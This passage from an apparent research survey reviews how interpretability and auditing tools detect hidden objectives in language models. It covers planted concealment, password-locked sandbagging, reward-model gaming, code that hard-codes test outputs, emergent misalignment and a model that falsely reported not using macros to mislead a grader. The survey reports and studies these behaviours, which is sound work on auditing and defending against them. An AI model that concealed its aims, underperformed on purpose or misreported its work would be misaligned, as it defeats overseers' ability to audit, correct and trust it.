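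Asking the copy about its aim has produced little. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to it, including whether it had a hidden objective, and judged both it and the ordinary Llama model unreliable at introspection. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained a set of additional weights on hundreds of models with known implanted behaviours, so that each model would describe its own. With these weights, the copy reported 16 of its 52 behaviours over 100 questions, compared with 2 without them. One of the 16 was a behaviour it had never been trained to show. But it never stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. This could be because no such aim unites the behaviours, or because the weights had been trained to report one behaviour per model. Shenoy and colleagues conclude only that the method doesn't necessarily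 bring out a root cause.

In 2026, an independent researcher posted two small, informal analyses of the copy on an online forum. The first compared 3,573 pairs of replies to the same prompts. In each pair, one reply concealed the objective and the other confessed it. Of the roughly 65,000 features in Goodfire's SAE for layer 50, 43 were reliably more active on the concealing replies. One was most active on stock phrases about being an AI language model, and another on replies that praised the question and then avoided it. Some of the differences were already present in the ordinary Llama model, so part of what the SAE detected was probably the style of an evasive answer. The researcher did not alter any of these features. One feature listed as passing the statistical threshold has a reported value that fails it.

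The second analysis followed four of the features through the copy's training. The two just described showed almost no difference between concealing and confessing replies until the copy was trained against confessing, when a clear difference appeared. This fits the copy's earlier frankness and suggests that it learned to conceal separately, and that concealment doesn't follow from the aim of pleasing reward models.

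The same researcher also told the copy that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred some feature of a text, such as bullet points or historical figures, and then asked it an ordinary question. The copy's replies matched the stated preference 80.0 per cent of the time for both reward models and peer reviewers, and 78.4 per cent for general readers, with 750 replies for each. The copy gave reward models no special treatment, which agrees with the weak result on news articles. But the scoring was crude, counting any reply with more than three line breaks as using bullet points, and the researcher collected no replies without a stated preference, so many replies could have matched by chance.

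## Which tools found hidden objectives in auditing tests

Lindsey and colleagues already knew the objective when they traced the model trained to please reward models. Auditing games test whether a tool also helps investigators who have to discover the objective. The organisers planted the objective, so they can check the investigators' answers.

### Blind audits of one hidden objective

In Marks and colleagues' original 2025 game, three of the four teams found the hidden objective. With so few teams, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 20 to 99 per cent. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that human games are also hard to repeat, because they depend on available auditors and nobody can play again after learning the answer.

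In July 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on an AI agent built to play the same game. It could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. Working alone, it found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on an early guess, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, raising the success rate to 42 per cent. At least one of four independent agents would succeed about 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). If the researchers pooled more than four, the agents must often have made the same mistakes, or the pooling missed some right answers.

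The researchers reported that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. The two may overlap. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) recall in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents about the Oxford study, but failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents. Some of the passages that most activate a feature in the first SAE describe the fictional study, so that SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Lindsey and colleagues' transcoder had the same advantage. The Anthropic researchers also developed their agent on this game, so its success rates may be higher than they would be on other models.

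### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Marks and Wang had all worked on the public Llama copy of the model trained to please reward models. With other researchers, they then built AuditBench to compare tools on many models. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. Not all 14 behaviours are goals in the sense used here. Steering conversations to make the user emotionally attached tends towards an outcome, but becoming much peppier as a conversation goes on is a habit of style.

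Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. At this stage, the models trained on conversations confessed to their behaviour on about 9 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51 per cent.

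The researchers then trained the models to conceal these behaviours in two ways. In the milder version, a model imitated replies from which another model had removed the confessions. The stricter version also penalised the original confessing replies, which cut the confession rates to about 1 and 2 per cent. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

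The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if a grading model judged that any of them captured the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model in every set-up, so the overall success rate for each set-up is based on 896 runs. The table gives the overall rates they reported.

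| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | The agent has the target continue plain text, write the user's next message, or finish a reply whose opening words the agent supplies | 34.5–35.0% |
| Automated text completion | Another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results | 58.0% |
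| Automated user sampling | The same, for user messages | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | The same, for supplied openings | 51.6% |
| Petri | The agent reads summaries of 50 conversations held by a separate auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | The agent compares normal replies with replies produced while adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three prompting tools raised the agent's success by 16 to 23 points when another model wrote the inputs in bulk, but did not raise it when the agent had to operate the tools itself.

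Five of the set-ups used the target's internal activity: steering towards honesty, steering towards confession, an SAE, the logit lens (which converts a middle layer's activations directly into token scores) and activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words). The SAE and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

The average effect of the five internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, the tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. This was their largest gain, but automated prompting helped more. On models trained on conversations and given the same concealment training, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. After the stricter concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points on the document models and 3.8 points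 on the conversation models, compared with chat alone.

### From a list of features to a hypothesis

The SAE set-up tested one way of using features. The researchers ran the target on 50 fixed prompts, took the 50 most active features at each token in layer 50, and used a language model to discard those that were grammatical or formed no coherent group. The agent received the labels of the remaining features. The SAE was Goodfire's public one for the ordinary Llama model. The agent could not choose the prompts or steer with the features, and the tool did not compare the target's features with those of the original model. The weak result is therefore evidence against giving an investigator a filtered list of labels. It is less informative about the closer analysis in which Lindsey and colleagues compared prompts with and without the chat format and then altered the features they found.

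The list of SAE features helped the agent considerably with one behaviour. A model trained on documents about being sceptical of AI regulation expressed that scepticism only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. The list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to question the model about AI policy until the bias became clear. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with automated prefilling or text completion.

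None of the internal tools helped with the model that praised only Anthropic researchers. Automated user sampling helped in 15 of 16 runs on the document model and 14 of 16 on the conversation model. When the target had to write the user's messages, it often invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies. The internal tools had read activations from generic prompts, in which nobody claimed to work at Anthropic. If the relevant features are active only when the model meets such a user, a list compiled from generic prompts would not include them, even if the dictionary were good. The bias features that Lindsey and colleagues found were active in every conversation they tried, but an auditor can't count on features being active that widely.

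Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by asking a grading model whether a tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that the agent underused its tools. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill replies, it often supplied openings that the audited model would probably have written anyway.

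A tool can also make an investigator miss something it would otherwise have found. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They found deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed up these false confessions.

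The remaining reason, which bears most directly on feature dictionaries, is that the grading model knew the answer and only had to recognise evidence for it, while the agent had to think of the answer. One of the targets responds to impossible coding problems with code that just returns what the tests expect. The SAE list for this model included features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a useful clue for anyone who already knows the behaviour. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Agents also misread the Petri summaries, which plainly described the increasingly peppy model's growing enthusiasm, and took that enthusiasm for sycophancy.

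Some of the gap is due to the agent, Haiku 4.5, which is only moderately good at investigating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents improve. But the label only names a subject, such as AI regulation, so even a better agent would have to work out what the model tends to do about it.

### What planting leaves behind

The agent's success rate varied more between the 56 models than between most of the tools. Averaged over the set-ups, it succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on document models with the milder concealment training, but only 22.2 per cent on conversation models with the stricter kind. On that hardest group, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

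Automated text completion, the best tool overall, succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on the easiest group and 82.6 per cent on document models with the stricter training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this result fits the training format. A model that has read 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 tends to write more of them when asked to continue plain text, so the tool may be retrieving the documents that planted the behaviour.

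Internal methods can benefit from the same kind of leak. Minder and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, meaning further training on one limited subject. The agent inferred the subject significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. For some models trained on synthetic documents, simple interpretability methods could recover the subject of the training data. For this reason, Sheshadri and colleagues think their own models may be easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerges more diffusely. Success on planted behaviours therefore overestimates how well these tools would find an unplanned one, particularly if the planted behaviour came from training on documents.

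### Deliberate underperformance

A planted behaviour is not always easy to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a game in which a blue team had to identify models that were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities in tests. Sandbagging matters because developers use such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. A red team prepared five models. Two performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign but had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives.

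After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, prompting the models and applying probes for deception, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers and missed a real one. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test task restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that task, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

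The blue team did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues applied Goodfire's public SAE to the two sandbaggers, both versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Features for programming errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active. They tended to appear more than in the ordinary Llama model, whose top features more often concerned the task, such as step-by-step mathematical reasoning. The blue team might have found this suspicious if it had seen it during the game.

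Other evidence from the SAE was harder to use. A feature labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active in one sandbagger during tests than during ordinary requests, compared with the same model when given the password. But it was not among the most active features, its strength correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging, and the blue team had no access to the unlocked or original models needed for the comparison. The ordinary Llama model would also have looked suspicious, because its most active feature during the tests was one for explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request, although it refused nothing. Taylor and colleagues were "largely divided" on how much SAEs would have helped. Their analysis can't settle the question, because it covered two models, involved no blind investigators and did not alter any features.

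The way a model is trained to sandbag may make the sandbagging hard to detect with any tool. The red team trained one of the sandbaggers to reproduce a weaker model's output probabilities, without teaching it why. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such training may instil reflexes without giving the model a robust conception of itself as underperforming. An investigator looking for a concept of deliberate failure may then find little, because the model can behave as if it had an aim without representing one. Probes did indicate deception in this model, so its underperformance was not purely a reflex, but they failed to catch the other sandbagger, which underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges.

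### Descriptions of activations in words

The agent in AuditBench did better with activation oracles than with SAEs, probably in part because it received sentences instead of lists of labels. To make an oracle, researchers train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, using examples where they know the right answer. For example, they might instruct a model to discuss quantum paradoxes, then give the oracle activations from that conversation and ask what the assistant is trying to talk about.

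An oracle can describe a combination of concepts that no single feature covers, but its answer can also be a guess based on the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. Asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about how memorable a brand name was. The team used a minimal training recipe, which probably made these problems worse.

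Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own method, the natural-language autoencoder, does not need questions or known answers. Like an SAE, it learns by rebuilding activations, but the intermediate step is a piece of text. A copy of the model called the verbaliser receives an activation vector *h* and writes a description *z*. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to recover the vector. Training makes the following error as small as possible:

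$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

Here AV is the verbaliser, AR is the reconstructor, and the average is over activations from a large body of text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction. The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained,

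$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two copies could in principle meet this objective with a private code instead of readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, which kept the descriptions in ordinary English. To check for a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse.

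They also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet about the carrot with "rabbit", as Claude 3.5 Haiku had, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed rabbit to mouse, habit to house and carrots to cheese in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations at the line break. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some verses were garbled.

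In another experiment, the model's instructions offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for a random odd number. The model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, odd answers became much more common. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the situation and not just the probability of certain words. The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

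### The reward-model objective without its documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model trained to please reward models. They trained an SAE and a natural-language autoencoder on generic text only, at the layer just before the model's midpoint where Lindsey and colleagues had found the main bias feature. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that did not know of the original game. To win, it had to establish that the model knew of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits such as adding chocolate.

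Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the model's training data, agents with the natural-language autoencoder won 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Agents without it won less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to show one of its habits and read the autoencoder's descriptions across the reply. Some descriptions identified the habit as an instance of known reward-model biases. These mentions appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the Assistant's turn, where Lindsey and colleagues also often saw the bias features.

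The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general, the connecting concept that the agents needed for their answer. The public Llama copy did have a feature that linked many of the biases, but its label was misleading.

Several choices favoured the natural-language autoencoder. The verbaliser and reconstructor started as copies of the target model, so their weights contained traces of the invented documents. Both tools read a layer that earlier work on this model had picked out. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a layer two thirds of the way through the network, the descriptions no longer mentioned reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read. The researchers had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from model internals, although they applied the same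 rules to every set-up.

Training data could still be the better source when agents had the right part of it. Agents that could search only the first-stage text, which included the invented documents, often searched for something like "reward model" and found the study almost at once. Agents that could search all the data did worse because they assumed that the fault came from later training and looked mainly there. The natural-language autoencoder mostly distracted the first group. It did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found in any set-up, but it helped them link a behaviour they had seen to the general aim behind it.

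The descriptions also contain invented details, such as phrases that aren't in the text and historical figures who don't appear in it. Claims about broad themes are more reliable than claims about details, and so are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. An auditor can check a quotation against the text but can't check a statement about the model's intentions that way. The verbaliser is itself a large language model and might infer a motive that the activation does not contain. A linear SAE is much less able to do this. Each activation also takes about 500 tokens to describe, so reading every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

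### Tools in audits with no planted answer

Anthropic has used these methods on its own models before release, when nobody knows the right answer. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros (stored sequences of commands), but it used one and then added a variable to its script stating that it had not. The natural-language autoencoder described the model as reasoning about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead the grader, none of which appeared in what the model wrote. *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of the system card reporting Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, describes how an automated program flagged training transcripts in which particular SAE features were unusually active. Some of these transcripts showed the model manipulating people or bypassing security. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active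 as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

These findings gave researchers places to look, but a description of a grader does not prove that the model was trying to please one. The evidence for these methods is stronger where researchers can predict how the readings should change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. On Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed signs of awareness more often when the researchers steered the model towards that suspicion and less often when they steered it away. The signs also tended to become less common when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Anthropic reports such signs on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, and on less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The percentages depend on how many tokens the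 researchers sample, so they are useful for comparing situations but do not measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to check one such finding. Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and later relied on that result. In the attribution graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. The graph also showed that both the earlier answer and the tool's answer contributed to the reply, the earlier one more strongly. Because nobody had planted this behaviour, it cannot be scored like an auditing game.

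None of AuditBench's 13 set-ups gave the investigator attribution graphs, and neither the sandbagging audit nor the 2026 audit of the reward-model objective used them to search for the planted answer. SAEs, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders all describe what a model represents, so these three audits compare ways of reading representations with one another and with prompting. They do not directly compare features with mechanisms.

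A fair comparison would give equally skilled investigators the same model and the same amount of time, with feature dictionaries for some and graphs for others. It would also score finding a hidden behaviour separately from finding what connects several of them. A graph explains an output the model has already produced, so it could do little for an investigator who never sees the model flatter the Anthropic researcher. It might do more for one who has already seen the chocolate, the closing verse and the advice to vote, and wants to know whether they have a common cause.

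## Character traits as directions in the network

The odd habits of the model trained to please reward models had a common cause in its concept of what reward models like. Character could also explain scattered habits. If a junior employee flatters her boss, agrees with every client and never sends back a bad draft, we might call her a people-pleaser and predict her next move without supposing that she wants any particular outcome. On the corresponding view of language models, the network represents a character, and its apparent motive is that character's usual way of acting. This is the strongest recent case for looking for motives among representations, because researchers can find a direction for a trait, change the network's activity along it, and get different behaviour on almost any subject.

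### Building a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or a tendency to agree with the user. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding these vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues adapted it in 2026 to follow traits through a model's training (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*).

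Researchers begin with two opposing prompts, one that makes the model act out the trait and one that makes it act out the opposite. The model answers a set of questions under each. Another language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard the answers that fall short. At a chosen layer, they average the residual stream over the tokens of the remaining answers and subtract one average from the other:

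$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Here $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average for answers that show the trait and $\bar{h}^{-}$ is the average for answers that show the opposite. Whatever the two sets share, such as their subject matter, largely cancels out. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction, giving 100 answers for each trait.

To monitor a trait, researchers measure how far the activations lie along the direction, $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$. To steer, they add some of the direction while the model writes:

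$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where μ is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer and *c* sets the strength. With invented numbers in two dimensions, suppose the average is (3, 1) for malicious answers and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so *v* = (2, 0). A new answer at (2.5, 4) reads 2.5, closer to the malicious average of 3 than to the harmless one of 1. If μ is 5, steering with *c* = 0.4 adds 2 to the first number, which moves a harmless answer at (1, 1) to (3, 1).

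The readings work better for some traits than for others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports strong linear relationships for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, with the vectors accounting for 73 to 90 per cent of the variation. They accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in sycophancy and 34 per cent in hallucination. An auditor could therefore measure flattery much less reliably than toxic language.

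Researchers can also take the readings before training begins. If the replies in a training set lie further along the malice direction than the model's own replies to the same questions, training on them should make the model more malicious. Moskvoretskii and colleagues list filtering out unsafe training data as one use of persona vectors.

### What changes when a model learns bad advice

Narrow training can change a model's apparent character in unintended ways. Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the malicious answers largely disappeared.

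The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a reasoning model, although it supplied only a score for each answer and no examples to copy. Wang and colleagues think this may be because training draws on a representation the model already has. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the retrained reasoning models.

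The researchers looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o using an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the model's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, ranked the features by how much their activity had risen, and selected the top 1,000. They then steered with each of these and kept the ten that had the strongest effect on misalignment without making more than 10 per cent of the answers incoherent. Strengthening these features made the original model misaligned, and weakening them reduced misalignment in the retrained models.

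The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Six of the other nine features are related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. The change in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment.

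The researchers could also reverse the change quickly. They retrained the model that had learned from insecure code on secure code, using 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps. But after retraining, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code, so the broad character had mostly gone while some of the narrow habit remained.

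This was an easier problem than an audit because Wang and colleagues already knew the bad behaviour, could elicit it at will, and had the model from before the training for comparison. When they repeated the ranking using only the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they needed the test questions to find out which of those features caused the behaviour.

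A follow-up in December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the features whose activity had fallen most. The largest drop was in a feature for clear, practical explanation. This feature is most active at the marker that opens the Assistant's reply, where the reward-bias features were also active. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. But suppressing many of the features that could repair a misaligned model did little to corrupt a good one. Bad training therefore seems to strengthen a misaligned character as well as weaken the usual one.

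### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic turned findings like these into a general account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, when it learns to predict text written by and about people, and that later training (post-training) refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the resulting product's behaviour follows largely from the Assistant's traits.

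The account predicts that if a developer rewards an answer, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would give that answer in that situation. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a customer's code is probably careless, malicious or joking, so training on such code makes those traits more likely. If the user has asked for insecure code, writing it shows only a willingness to follow instructions. As the account predicts, training on the same code with such a request added does not produce broad misalignment.

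Several experiments support the claim that models learn characters before they become assistants. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy after the first 0.22 per cent of the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Because a model at that stage can't follow instructions, they had it continue descriptions of a character called Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm". The vectors from these early versions still steered the finished chat model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps 275 roles in three open models with similar methods. Marks and colleagues describe the results as showing that the Assistant lies at one end of an axis, near helpful professional characters, and that the same axis exists in the models before they become assistants. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models trained on stories took on the behaviour of whichever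 characters were more like an assistant.

The most direct causal test is in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Nadaf had an unmodified 14-billion-parameter model read the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, so the difference in activations could only reflect what the model had read about the speaker. He extracted a small set of directions from these differences. Removing them from the residual stream throughout harmful training reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. However, removing them during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have prevented broad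 misalignment by preventing the model from learning anything from the harmful training. Nadaf also tested only one model.

The evidence that models reuse old characters is also biased. Marks and colleagues point out that representations from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would mostly find reused ones. The OpenAI study has this limitation because its SAE learned its features from pretraining text. The SAE could show that an existing feature had become more active, but a representation formed during the bad training might have ended up in the reconstruction error.

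Other findings suggest that bad training does more than choose a character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), training a model to play a persona left the direction that separates true statements from false ones almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97. In emergently misaligned models the similarity was about 0.58, so the training seems to have partly altered what the model treats as true. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct and stable. The paper proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving its personas' answers to questionnaires. If the Assistant still became malicious, the shift in character would not depend on the damage.

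It is also unclear which properties of the training text cause emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the SAE comparison on four open models and found that steering individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. But a relevant subject alone did not make a text cause emergent misalignment. The structure of the replies, or phrasing typical of model-written text, was also important. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found that wrong advice alone produced almost no misalignment in two smaller open models, whereas advice written in an evil character made them clearly misaligned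 with almost no loss of general knowledge.

### Does a trait specify an outcome?

Persona features do well on the three tests for a candidate goal. The toxic persona feature was active in all the misaligned models and across unrelated questions, which is evidence that it is stable. Someone who had identified it could have predicted that a model trained on bad car advice would also give bad answers about money. Strengthening or weakening the feature shifts the model's answers in opposite directions, while random changes of the same size did not shift them in Nadaf's experiment.

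However, a goal is a tendency to bring about a certain outcome, and many traits are not tied to one. A sarcastic person, for example, could have almost any goal. Strengthening a toxic persona feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and the researchers scored single answers to questions such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. Either a villain or a comedian playing one might say they would seize power. To show that the model was pursuing harm, researchers would have to give it a long task and see whether it found new ways to cause the same harm when circumstances changed.

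Nadaf's results rule out the simplest version of this objection, that the directions only capture a tone of voice. He built a comparable set of directions for style, such as formal versus casual, and about 82 per cent of the persona directions lay outside it. But he contrasted reckless speakers with careful ones, and recklessness doesn't imply any particular outcome either, since a reckless doctor and a reckless investor take similar risks for different ends.

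Persona vectors are least informative about the traits closest to having a goal. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, built vectors for 53 traits in two open models. Nine of the traits concerned how an AI agent works on tasks, including "goal-oriented", "autonomous" and "opportunistic". Both models already showed all nine strongly without steering. Adding the vectors raised the scores for these traits by an average of 3.8 points out of 100 in one model and 2.4 in the other, compared with 21.4 and 11.3 for general traits such as sarcasm. The high starting scores left less room for a rise, and the experiments only added vectors, so we don't know whether subtracting one would make a model less goal-oriented. Even if it did, being goal-oriented in general is different from having a particular goal.

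Different directions can steer a model towards the same trait, so successful steering also doesn't show that any one of them is the trait. The earliest vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they steered the finished model towards the same traits. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a vector built to reduce sycophancy with vectors for critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge. The role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the sycophancy vector, but reduced sycophancy 68 per cent as much in one model and 98 per cent as much in another. The paper cautions that different directions need not mean different mechanisms. Both kinds of vector might feed into the same later computation, though a sceptic might instead disagree with users for reasons unrelated to whatever makes the model flatter them.

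A related problem is that bad behaviour has several parts. In the OpenAI study, the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for satire could increase factual errors. Each kind of bad training produced a different mixture of faults, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. "Evil" may therefore be a convenient name for a region of related traits.

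Two models can share a trait without sharing a goal. Suppose one model agrees with people out of habit and another agrees to get high marks from a grader. Both would agree on ordinary questions, so the contrasting prompts could yield much the same sycophancy vector in each, and steering along it would make both more agreeable. The models would differ only when agreeing lowered their marks, and an investigator would have no reason to expect that difference from a vector averaged over ordinary answers.

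Steering shows that the same toxic persona feature contributes to "rob a bank" when a user needs money and to dangerous advice when someone asks about scuba diving without training, but it doesn't show how the network gets from the trait to each answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that understanding those steps may require studying circuits. Zeng and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trace control of a persona to particular attention heads. An attribution graph could add the next steps, as one did for the closing verse in the model trained to score well with reward models.

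### Whether a character could be all the motive there is

A defender of the persona view can reply that this sets a higher standard for networks than for people. We often explain what someone does by saying that he is vain or loyal, without citing a separate representation of an outcome. A character also brings goals with it. Marks and colleagues argue that to predict what a character will say, a model has to represent the character's preferences, intentions and beliefs, so an ambitious Assistant would want things that ambitious people want. The network could then work out the outcome afresh in each situation, as Sen Sharma and colleagues proposed for the sub-tasks of a coding model.

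One of their examples shows a character acquiring a goal in this way. They started Claude Opus 4's reply with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Its training probably didn't reward that goal. Paperclips are a standard example in stories about AI takeover, and the model apparently supplied a goal that suited the kind of character those words implied. Because the opening words already stated that there was a secret goal, the reply is not evidence that the model had one beforehand.

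The reply works best if the character is stable. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes passing characters from personas, which have a stable profile that can be recognised again. If the Assistant is a persona in this sense, its traits could function as a standing motive. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent a persona will be after further training, or whether the persona will explain all of the network's behaviour.

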